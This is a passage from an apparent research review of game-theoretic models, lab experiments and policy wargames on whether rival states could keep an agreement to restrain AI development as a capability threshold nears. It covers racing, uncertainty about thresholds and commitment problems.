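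In models where chance plays a larger part, a firm needs a larger lead to decide the race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap between them narrows. A later experiment, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, gave their theory only limited support. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, likewise conclude that both firms speed up if the follower draws level. In Lippman and McCardle (1987), *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, two identical firms get better at research as they go, and the follower drops out once the leader is significantly ahead. If the firms value the invention differently, or one is more efficient, the leader may drop out instead.

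Effort in these multistage models also depends on how many stages each firm still has to complete. Firms that start out even may therefore compete hard early on and ease off near the end if one pulls ahead. In AI, the pressure to race could likewise fall as the threshold approached, provided that one side had an unmistakable lead.

Laggards don't ease off in every model. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) assumes that a firm's past research keeps contributing to its chance of success. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can then reduce its effort, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Competition isn't necessarily fiercest when the firms are level. Doraszelski gives the example of Intel, which promised a more energy-efficient Pentium after the smaller company Transmeta unveiled an energy-efficient chip in 2000. The follower may still work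 less than the leader early in the race if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. This might be true of automated AI research, since better AI systems would speed up the work on their successors.

These firms have made no promise to hold back, so the models only indirectly show when a restraint agreement would fail. A follower that would have given up anyway should lose little by holding back, while a close rival should lose a lot. A state that is behind in an AI race also has more reason to keep going, or to sabotage the leader, than a firm in the same position in a patent race. The firm can quit and stop spending money, losing only the prize, whereas a state that quits may be left unable to resist the winner and also gives up useful products along the way.

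A wide gap does not guarantee that the leader will cooperate either. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines a pact in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard promises not to pursue the most dangerous kind. If the rewards for winning are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is nearly level would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to offer anything. Paying the laggard to stay out may fail because the leader could stop once it was safely ahead. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to honor the agreement.

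### Racing by cutting corners

A restraint agreement may also regulate how carefully its members develop AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that teams can win by neglecting safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams also have a level of enmity, and at the maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

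If all capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead over the second team, up to a limit of 1. With a lead of 0.2, for example, the leader sets safety at 0.2, which makes its score equal to the second team's capability. The second team could then draw level only by abandoning safety completely, but it would gain nothing because its own AI would be certain to fail. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. If the lead is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

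This race model does not include time. Each competitor chooses once, and only the gap between competitors matters, so the danger is greatest when they are equal, whether they are ten years or ten days from finishing. The two-state model by Roussel and colleagues gives a similar result.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the race, which offers one way to account for distance again. In their model, the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to, and the decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much more likely. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88% chance when m = 20. States have little reason to sacrifice safety when the extra performance hardly changes their chances of winning, and the risk of disaster is generally higher in more decisive races.

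Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is often low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

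This fits the theory, but the United States also entered the Second World War in December 1941, which would have been a reason to hurry anyway. The example suggests that urgency and technical clarity can rise together, but it is weaker evidence that one causes the other.

### What the rivals can see

All of these results depend on what each rival knows about the other.

| Model | What a rival can observe |
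|---|---|
| Rotemberg and Saloner | Every firm's choices, once the period is over |
| Abraham and colleagues | The other country's pace in every earlier round, as well as all payoffs and p |
| Aarne and Petrie | A defection, after a delay that affects P(W|D) |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | The other firm's research so far, either at once or after a delay |
| Harris and Vickers | How many stages the other firm has left |
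| Lippman and McCardle | How far ahead or behind the other firm is |
| Doraszelski | The other firm's stock of knowledge |
| Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Three versions: nobody's capability, only one's own, or everyone's |

None of the models in the table lets a state misread an innocent act as a defection. A real verification system would make such errors, and permanent punishment would then end an agreement that nobody had broken.

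The table also mixes observation of conduct, such as whether a country has accelerated, with observation of capability, meaning how close the country is to the threshold. Better observation of conduct makes restraint easier in the repeated games, because states can punish only what they detect. Better observation of capability has less predictable effects.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can be harmful. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a disaster usually requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if they are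 evenly matched.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this last comparison can go the other way. Public information still leads close rivals to cut corners, but it also lets rivals who are far apart relax. The second effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. If decisiveness rises as a threshold approaches, publishing capabilities could be reassuring early on but dangerous near the threshold. An agreement might then work better if inspectors could confirm that a state is complying without revealing how advanced its AI is, although compliance tests may reveal some of that anyway.

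Emery-Xu and colleagues find historical examples of both effects. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority while he underestimated Soviet progress. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was ahead but within reach, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. With long-range missiles, secrecy made the United States hurry, and public information might have slowed it down. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of these missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

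## Theory of uncertain thresholds

A government that wants to cheat just before a capability threshold has to know where the threshold is. If nobody knows, the time when the incentive to cheat is strongest depends on where the rivals believe the threshold is and on how those beliefs change as AI advances.

### A prize at an unknown point

Suppose a prize worth 100 goes to the first state that reaches a certain step of capability. The temptation to defect is then 100 times the hazard, measured here per step instead of per round. If both states know that the prize is at step 50, the temptation is zero until one of them reaches step 49, when it rises to 100.

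Suppose they know only that the prize lies somewhere from step 41 to step 60, with every step equally likely. The temptation at the first step is 5, but each step that passes without a crossing leaves fewer places where the prize could be. After step 55 only five remain, so the hazard is 20%, and after step 59 it is 100%. The temptation now peaks at step 59 instead of step 49, and the peak is as high as before.

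Other beliefs produce no peak. A state might give every new step a 5% chance of winning the prize, however many steps have already passed. It might also doubt that the prize exists. In the last column of the table, a state at step 40 thinks there is a 50% chance that the prize exists and that, if it does, each step has a 10% chance of winning it.

| Last step passed without a crossing | Prize known to be at 50 | Equally likely at 41 to 60 | Always 5% a step | Prize may not exist |
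|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 | 0 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 49 | 100 | 9.1 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 55 | – | 20 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 59 | – | 100 | 5 | 1.2 |

Different evidence would justify each belief. A state can locate a threshold precisely if it can calculate where the threshold lies or has watched a rival cross it. The wartime estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, were close to such a calculation by 1942.

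A bounded range requires a reason to rule out everything beyond the upper limit. For example, if automated AI research means that AI can do every task on a fixed list, the threshold cannot lie beyond the last task. A constant hazard makes sense if success depends on a missing idea that any experiment might supply, and a failed experiment doesn't change the next one's chance of success. The hazard falls if many predicted breakthroughs have failed to arrive. Published AI forecasts differ by many years and do not settle which of these beliefs is right.

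The late peak in the bounded case is also less likely than it may appear from the table. At step 40, the chance that the prize will still be unclaimed after step 55 is only one in four, and the chance that it will be unclaimed after step 59 is one in twenty. A complete freeze would again hold the temptation steady, this time because nobody would learn that the later steps did not contain the prize.

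A long detection lag makes the peak come earlier. If a defector can take five steps before its rival responds, its expected gain in the bounded case is 25 at step 40, 50 at step 50 and 100 at step 55. With a constant hazard, the expected gain is about 23 at every step.

The speed of AI progress also matters, because governments plan in years. With a constant hazard of 5% per step, the chance of reaching the threshold within a year is 5% if AI advances one step a year and about 40% if it advances ten. The temptation to break an agreement could therefore rise steeply as progress accelerates, even if nobody learned anything about where the threshold was.

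### A danger at an unknown point

If crossing the threshold brings a prize, certainty about where it lies makes the temptation to go on concentrate at that point. Certainty has the opposite effect if crossing harms everyone, because every state then has a reason to stop just short of the threshold.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, works this out for greenhouse gases. Each of N countries cuts its emissions by q, and the cuts add up to Q. A country's payoff is

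bQ − cq²/2,

minus a further loss X if Q falls short of the total needed to prevent a catastrophe. The first term is the benefit of slowing gradual climate change, and the second is the country's own cost.

In Barrett's numerical example, there are 20 countries, b and c are both 1, and preventing the catastrophe takes a total cut of 600, or 30 each. A country that cuts by 1 while the others cut by 30 saves 449.5 in costs, but it loses 29 in ordinary benefits and triggers the catastrophe. If X is above 420.5, each country does better by keeping its promise as long as the others keep theirs. This is a coordination game, so a treaty only has to specify what each country should do. If X is between 50 and 420.5, the group still gains by preventing the catastrophe, but each country gains by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

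Suppose the required total could be anywhere from 590 to 610. To be safe, the countries must cut by 610, or 30.5 each. A country that cuts slightly less saves about 29.5 for each unit it holds back, and each unit raises the chance of catastrophe by only one in twenty, so the risk deters it only if X is above 590. If the range is 550 to 650, X must be above 3,150. These minimums follow from the paper's formula for a country's best reply, but Barrett's own table gives higher ones, 8,703 and 9,923. With either set of figures, doubt about the threshold weakens each country's incentive far more than it weakens the case for acting together, which requires an X of only 55 for the narrow range and 78 for the wider one.

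Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. If countries care about average outcomes, they can substitute the expected loss for X and reason as before. A laboratory experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg strongly supports the prediction that uncertainty about the location of the danger matters more than uncertainty about its severity.

Better science could in principle restore the coordination game. Some natural systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which might serve as a warning. Barrett cautions that this slowdown can fail to occur before a real threshold and can occur without one. Even a correct warning comes only near the threshold, when stopping in time may be very expensive or impossible.

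For AI, the threshold might be the level of capability at which people lose control. If two states knew that this would happen at step 50, and feared it more than they wanted any prize, each would stop at step 49 even without inspectors. But unlike in Barrett's climate case, a single state could cross the AI threshold for everyone and might win a prize by doing so.

The outcome then depends on which threshold the states can locate. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the danger would cause a loss of 100, and one threshold is known while the other is equally likely to be at any step from 41 to 60. If the danger is known to lie at step 50, a state will stop at step 49, because the next step brings certain disaster for an expected gain of only about 9. If the prize is known to lie at step 45, a state at step 44 will take the next step, because the expected loss is only about 6. An agreement is therefore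 most at risk when the states know where the prize is but have only a vague idea of where the danger begins.

### How uncertainty could make a pause rational

Climate treaties divide the cost of preventing a danger, while AI rivals also compete for a prize. The two-state model of superintelligence by Roussel and colleagues includes both the danger and the prize. Each state either races or pauses. If the winner paused, its AI is safe. If it raced, its AI is safe with probability s, which the model sets at 0.85, and otherwise causes a catastrophe. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1.

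Racing makes a state more likely to win. The model uses a contest function, a formula that turns a lead into a chance of victory. If both states make the same choice, the one ahead by Δ wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses adds 1 − s, or 0.15, to its lead. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty, and the larger it is, the less any lead matters.

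Consider two evenly matched states with W = 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. When σ is 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.82(0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 if C is above 1.6, so a state will then answer a pause with a pause. The general condition is

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × L − 1,

where L is the state's chance of losing if both pause, or 0.5 here. When σ is 0.2, the lone racer wins only 68% of the time, and the required C is about 0.8.

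| Two evenly matched states, W = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lone racer wins | 82% | 68% |
| C needed to pause if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| C needed to pause even if the rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

These conditions produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. When σ is 0.1 and the rivals are evenly matched, both states race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption). If C is above 8.9, both pause regardless of what each expects the other to do (Safe Harmony). If C is between these values, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise (Trust).

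The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. Let C be 2 and the lead be 0.2. The leader pauses in any case because it is likely to win and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard races because cutting corners gives it a realistic chance of overtaking a careful leader. Two evenly matched states with the same C would be in Trust. If σ rises to 0.2, the laggard gains less from cutting corners and also pauses.

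A smaller prize also lowers the C needed for a mutual pause. With σ at 0.1 and evenly matched rivals, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the required C from 1.6 to 0.8, about as much as doubling σ does.

In the formula, σ is only randomness in which of the two states wins, and one of them always succeeds, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. If there were a 50% chance that neither state could succeed, the expected prize and the expected catastrophe would both halve, and the C needed for a pause would stay the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same formula, with σ equal to 1 divided by their measure of decisiveness. The result therefore supports their finding that decisive races are dangerous, but it is little evidence about the effect of doubt over where a threshold lies.

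The model also cannot show when a pause would end, because each state chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause until a little more safety was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. They also argue that growing concern about losing control of AI is making a moratorium more plausible, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence may show that the public and some officials are raising their estimates of C, but it does not show whether governments put it at 0.5 or at 5.

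### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Another argument for early agreements is that the parties cannot yet easily tell who will benefit from them. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people choosing a general and lasting constitutional rule cannot easily tell how it will affect them, so self-interest leads them towards rules that would be tolerable from any position. The political scientist Oran Young applied this "veil of uncertainty" to bargaining between states. *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people do not know their own roles in society. A government behind a veil of uncertainty knows who it is but struggles to predict how an institution will affect its interests over time.

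Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, models two countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's benefit per unit of clean-up is a random number between 0 and 1. Kolstad measures how hard it is to agree by the payment needed to persuade a reluctant country to accept the plan with the highest joint payoff. If clean-up costs are equal and neither country knows its benefit, both expect to gain from the plan and neither needs a payment.

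Once the countries learn their numbers, the agreement may leave one of them worse off. If A's number is 0.2, B's is 0.8, and both have a cost parameter of 1, the joint plan leaves A 0.28 worse off than it would be without an agreement, and B 0.62 better off. Kolstad's payoff formulas imply that one country would be better off without the agreement in about 71% of possible draws.

The same calculation shows that a deal signed behind the veil may not last. In the example, A would have signed willingly but would later want to leave. Kolstad compares negotiating before and after the facts are known, but does not follow a signed treaty from one period into the next.

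An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Suppose that a race costs each of two states, A and B, 20 and gives the winner 100. While they are evenly matched, each expects 30 from a race, so both prefer an agreement to hold back and share the benefits of AI equally, for 50 each. Then a breakthrough shows that A has a 90% chance of winning. A now expects 70 from racing, so it has a reason to leave the agreement, as it would with any chance above 70%. B would offer A a larger share, since B now expects −10 from a race, but A's promise to accept that share would face the same commitment problem as before.

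Some kinds of uncertainty do not help countries form an agreement, even at the start. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, distinguish uncertainty about who will gain from uncertainty about the total gain. In their model, if at least four countries are unsure who will gain, three of them can form a stable agreement before they find out, but only two can afterwards. If they are unsure only about the total, three can form a stable agreement whether or not they learn it first, and learning it lets them choose better policies.

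Payments between members can reverse the advantage of ignorance. With ten or more countries and a suitable payment scheme, countries that know who gains do better in total than countries that never find out, because they can form larger coalitions. Finus and Pintassilgo also consider countries that join in ignorance and learn the facts before deciding how much to do. The three-member agreement still holds in this case, but members in the model cannot withdraw after learning that the facts are unfavorable to them.

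Historical evidence on whether a veil of uncertainty helps countries cooperate is mixed. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper's study of a century of public health agreements, which concluded that countries seldom cooperated systematically while the costs were real and the benefits uncertain. Uncertainty about where an AI threshold lies may also do little to hide who is ahead. In Kolstad's model, a country needs a payment to join an agreement, even before the uncertainty is resolved, if its clean-up costs are less than half the other country's. A state with an obvious lead in AI might likewise demand special terms from the start.

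### Rivals with different private estimates

So far we have assumed that the rivals share the same uncertainty about where the threshold lies. In practice each would have its own secret experiments and analysts, and might reach a different estimate. Suppose A thinks the prize is equally likely to be at any step from 41 to 60, while B has privately concluded it is at step 45. When both are at step 44, the temptation is about 6 by A's estimate and 100 by B's. A might therefore judge the agreement safe while B prepares to break it.

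An agreement therefore lasts only as long as its most convinced member allows. If each member picks its estimate at random from steps 41 to 60, the earliest estimate will average about step 47 with two members and about step 44 with five. This estimate will usually be too early, so the first state to defect may well not find the threshold there. Its rivals could still respond by abandoning the agreement, and the race would begin long before anyone reached the real threshold.

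States also have to estimate how close their rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In Bas and Coe's model of strikes on weapons programmes, the estimated time until a programme succeeds predicts war better than the programme's existence does.

Secrecy sometimes prevents a race instead. South Africa began a hidden nuclear programme in 1971, completed its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own because they did not know how far behind they were, although few of its neighbours could have built a bomb anyway.

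In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, as in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, states that do not know even their own capability take no more risks than states that know only their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this ignorance as doubt about whether a state's resources contribute to progress, which resembles not knowing how far away a threshold is. It could therefore be safer for no state to know its capability than for each to know only its own.

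Whether the rivals should share what they know depends on the kind of threshold. If A shows B convincing evidence that people would lose control of AI at step 50, both have a reason to stop at step 49. But if the evidence instead shows that the decisive prize lies at step 50, A has told B when to defect. A single test of an AI system's research ability could reveal both thresholds.

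## Experiments and policy exercises with human players

Barrett's climate theory predicts that countries will stop just short of a shared danger if they know where it begins, and will go too far if they know only roughly where. Researchers can't test this on governments, so they have paid students to make similar choices with real money. Other experiments reproduce a shift in bargaining power. In policy exercises, people who work on AI act out a race between states and companies.

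### Stopping short of a shared danger

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had 20 poker chips and could contribute any number of them to a joint project. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every member of the group received €0.05 for each chip the group contributed. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

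When students each contributed 15 chips, they received €32.50 each, compared with €16 each if nobody contributed. The instructions did not mention climate change, so the game could equally represent AI rivals. Each chip would represent a unit of restraint, and the €15 loss would represent a disaster that harms everyone.

The students chose only once. Before choosing, each proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these announcements, but the pledges were not binding.

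Eight of the ten groups that knew the target reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups less successful. All ten reached 150 when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the target could be anything from 100 to 200, nine groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had only a 7% chance.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added three narrower ranges, with another ten groups for each. The first and last rows of the table repeat the 2012 results.

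| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average contribution per group | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

The other six groups still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss when the range was 145 to 155, but no group had any chance when it was 140 to 160.

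The payoffs explain why such a small change mattered so much. Contributing an expensive chip costs a student €0.95, net of the €0.05 returned. If the range is 145 to 155, one more chip can lower the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to that student. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip lowers the chance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish student keeps it. The group would still benefit from the contribution, because the same chip protects ten people. With these payoffs, the individual incentive to contribute disappears once the range is about 16 chips wide.

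The students' average pledge stayed between 14.7 and 15.8 chips in all five versions, while their average contribution fell from about 15 chips to fewer than 8. An AI agreement that rivals sign while the danger is still vague could therefore look as ambitious as one they sign later, but be much less reliable.

Two groups missed the target of 150 even though they knew it, in each case because one student contributed far less than promised. The other members could not respond, because everyone chose at the same time and the game then ended. States can watch one another for years and punish violations, so their promises should be more reliable than the students'.

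However, no student could gain anything by triggering the danger for the group, so the success rate of eight in ten is evidence only about cases where the danger is known and triggering it offers no such gain.

### Learning more halfway through

An agreement may begin under great uncertainty and continue while scientists learn more. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better information can rescue cooperation partway through. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and put them in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. After each round, players could see what the others had given. If the group's final total was below the target, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

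Ten groups knew from the start that the target was $120. The other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. At the start of round 6, twenty of those thirty unexpectedly received a narrower range.

| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Target is $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 61% |

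Contributions did not differ significantly between the four versions in the first five rounds. They then declined in the groups that learned nothing new. The wider warning did little to raise contributions. Contributions jumped after the narrower warning, and in the second half of the game these groups gave significantly more than the groups without a warning. They also had a better chance of avoiding the loss, 61% compared with 42%, but this difference could be due to luck because there were only ten groups of each kind.

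The groups with the narrower warning could have eliminated the risk of disaster by contributing $132, or $22 per player, but only two of the ten did. On average the groups gave about $124. Their proposals were close to $120, the middle of the range, which would leave a 50% chance of disaster. Negotiators given a similar estimate of where people would lose control of AI might also set their limit at the best guess rather than at the safe end of the range.

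Encouragingly, large initial uncertainty did not make the groups give up, and good information in round 6 still changed what they did. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that uncertainty did less damage here than in the German experiments, where groups with the widest range had almost no chance. Repeated play may be one reason, but the ranges also differed. In the Australian game, even the first dollar gave some protection, because the target might be close to zero. In the German game with a range of 100 to 200, the first 100 chips gave none.

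Hurlstone and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that suggest how to help a group reach a known final target. Milinski and colleagues added an intermediate target that groups had to reach by the middle of the game. Contributions peaked around that point and then dropped sharply, but the groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target. In a game by Tavoni and colleagues, a computer made three players give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. The groups then tended to keep this unequal pattern. When players could announce how much they planned to give, those who had given nothing promised to make up the difference, and far more groups reached the target.

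An AI agreement could also use intermediate targets. But players' effort dropped after the halfway point, and members of an agreement may likewise relax just as the threshold gets close if they treat an early inspection or deadline as the main test.

### Not knowing how much time is left

Rivals may know what they need to do but not how long they have to do it. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, studied this with 246 participants in Brussels, mostly students, in 41 groups of six. Each player had 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each round. Every group knew that it had to contribute 120 units in total. If it fell short, its players had a 90% chance of losing everything they had left.

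Some groups knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. In other groups, a virtual die gave the game a one in three chance of ending after each round from round 8 on. In the most uncertain version, the chance was one in five after each round from round 6 on. Players in every version knew that the expected length was ten rounds.

| When the game could end | Groups that reached the target | Players in successful groups who gave exactly an equal share |
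|---|---|---|
| After round 10 | 8 of 12 | 44% |
| From round 8 onwards | 9 of 14 | 31% |
| From round 6 onwards | 7 of 15 | 19% |

People contributed earlier when they were less sure when the game would end. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that, with a fixed ending, contributions dipped slightly after round 5 and recovered only in round 10. The groups that failed under a fixed ending always came very close to the target, so they might have reached it with a little less delay.

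Starting early did not make more groups succeed. The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance, although 41 groups are too few to show that timing uncertainty has no effect. Some groups were also unlucky, because eight of the 15 games in the most uncertain version ended by round 7, when a group contributing just enough to finish in ten rounds would have had only 84 units.

Uncertainty about the ending also led more players to give either less or more than an equal share. In successful groups, people tended to give more after the others had been generous. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy of copying what others did in the previous round. Tit for tat can build cooperation, but it can also spread a breakdown, so a false alarm could damage an AI agreement in which each side copies the other.

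These results suggest that, for an AI agreement, not knowing when a danger will arrive is less harmful than not knowing how much restraint is needed. An uncertain date might encourage governments to start safety research or build inspection systems early. But players in the game could not take back their contributions, while a state that has held back for five years can start racing in the sixth. Early restraint therefore gives less protection against a late defection than the game would suggest.

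### Fighting before the other side gets stronger

In the games so far, the players shared a loss and had equal power. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested the commitment problem from the bargaining models, in which one side expects to become weaker. Pairs of students divided $1 in each round. Player A proposed a split, and player B accepted or rejected it. Rejection represented war. Each player then paid $0.20, and a lottery decided who would receive the whole dollar in that round and every later one.

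A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance in every later round. Both players knew this from the start. After each round, the computer randomly determined whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing was 70% in some sessions and 30% in others, with 36 students playing each version.

When the chance of continuing was 70%, B could expect $2.13 from fighting in the first round. Accepting a peaceful split was worth no more than $1.56, even if A offered the entire first dollar, because A would take most of the money later. B should therefore reject every offer. When the chance of continuing was 30%, fighting was worth $0.80, and B should accept any first offer of at least $0.73.

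| First-round offers that B rejected, after practice | Short future (30%) | Long future (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of $0.70 or more | 35% | 61% |

The students behaved partly as the theory predicts. They fought more often when the future was longer, especially if A made a generous offer. The difference in fighting rates across all offers is only weak evidence, since chance alone would produce one at least that large in the predicted direction about 8% of the time. The difference for generous offers is much less likely to be due to chance.

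In the version with a short future, A should have been able to buy peace, but the average offer was only $0.63 even after practice. In the version with a long future, fighting was in theory always better for B, but B accepted more than a third of offers, so some people evidently keep the peace even when a simple calculation favors fighting.

Experience also mattered, as the difference in rejection rates appeared only once the students had played many opponents. In the first half of each session, the overall rates were almost the same, at 55% with a short future and 54% with a long one. Leaders approaching an AI threshold will have no practice rounds, so they might respond to an expected loss of power later than the models predict. But they will have advisers and intelligence agencies, and much more than a few dollars at stake.

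A long future helps cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in Tingley's game it gives the weakening side more to fear. Which effect is stronger in an AI agreement depends on whether the rivals expect to stay roughly equal. Tingley made the shift in power certain and gave the players no way to limit it. Chadefaux's theory implies that they might have avoided some of the fights if A could have agreed to grow less.

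None of these experiments is a race for a prize. The laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's patent-race model comes closer, but its results were mixed, so the idea that rivals try hardest when they are level has more support from mathematics than from observed behaviour.

### Acting out an AI race

Policy exercises restore the prize and give players far more freedom. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to develop advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), three of the people who ran the game describe 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024.

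A typical session had 8 to 12 players, usually in four teams, two for governments (the United States and China) and two for technology companies. Four sessions took place at AI companies, with staff taking part, and think tanks and other non-profit groups hosted seven. Others took place at universities, training courses, insurance companies and conferences. In at least ten sessions, most of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, most were training to do so.

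In each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and decided which AI research to pursue. Teams chose without knowing the other teams' choices, and could keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then announced the results. Research followed a chart with four levels, the highest of which was "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team built it, a dice roll determined whether it was safe.

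When players portrayed the American and Chinese leaders realistically, the race often led to last-minute negotiations. These usually failed to produce terms that both governments could accept. Even when the teams agreed, they often defected, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict.

Cheating was also common earlier in the game. A team playing Microsoft, for example, might sign a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then continue in secret. Teams often stole each other's models and research. When one national bloc was about to win, the losing bloc often used force to stop it from deploying its AI. The bargaining models predict this kind of preventive attack, although some players fought earlier in the game, over Taiwan.

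Several teams often reached the top level on the same final turn, so the winner had no lead to protect. This sometimes happened because one team had published a breakthrough that the others could use. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. The risk of disaster therefore rose with the number of teams at the top level, even if none of them gained a decisive advantage.

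In most games, governments acted too late. Companies developed new capabilities faster than the government teams could make rules for them, and the rules mostly responded to problems that had already appeared. Some governments took strong action on safety early but then turned to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best chances came from recognising the danger early, building trust over simulated years and then signing a treaty with rigorous verification. Even when nobody broke a treaty, dice rolls usually decided the final outcome.

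This is some evidence that early deals do better than late ones, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give a success rate for either, and they describe how common these events were with words such as "often" and "usually". Their evidence is mostly the facilitators' memories, with written records for 17 of the 43 games. Early deals may also have done better because the players who negotiated them were more cooperative to begin with, rather than because of the timing.

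The facilitators also had a large influence on the results. They helped design the game, judged whether actions succeeded, and shared their experiences with one another. One of their aims was to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI. They acknowledge that all this could have pushed the stories in particular directions. Many players were already worried about AI, particularly in the five conference sessions, which all took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is widespread.

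The game can show which plans players find tempting, what loopholes they look for and where an agreement confuses them. It cannot show that a real threshold exists, because the designers put one at the top of the research chart. It also cannot show how quickly real governments would negotiate. The 43 sessions took almost 200 hours in total, an average of less than five hours each, so a team that raced for most of a session had only minutes left to negotiate the future of AI.

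The late defections could also result from the short session. Players may break a promise because they know the game is about to end, even if nothing special happens at the top of the chart. Designers could separate the two explanations by hiding which turn is the last, as Fernández Domingos and colleagues did with a virtual die, and by letting some games continue after a team has crossed the threshold.

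## Statistical evidence from nuclear weapons programmes

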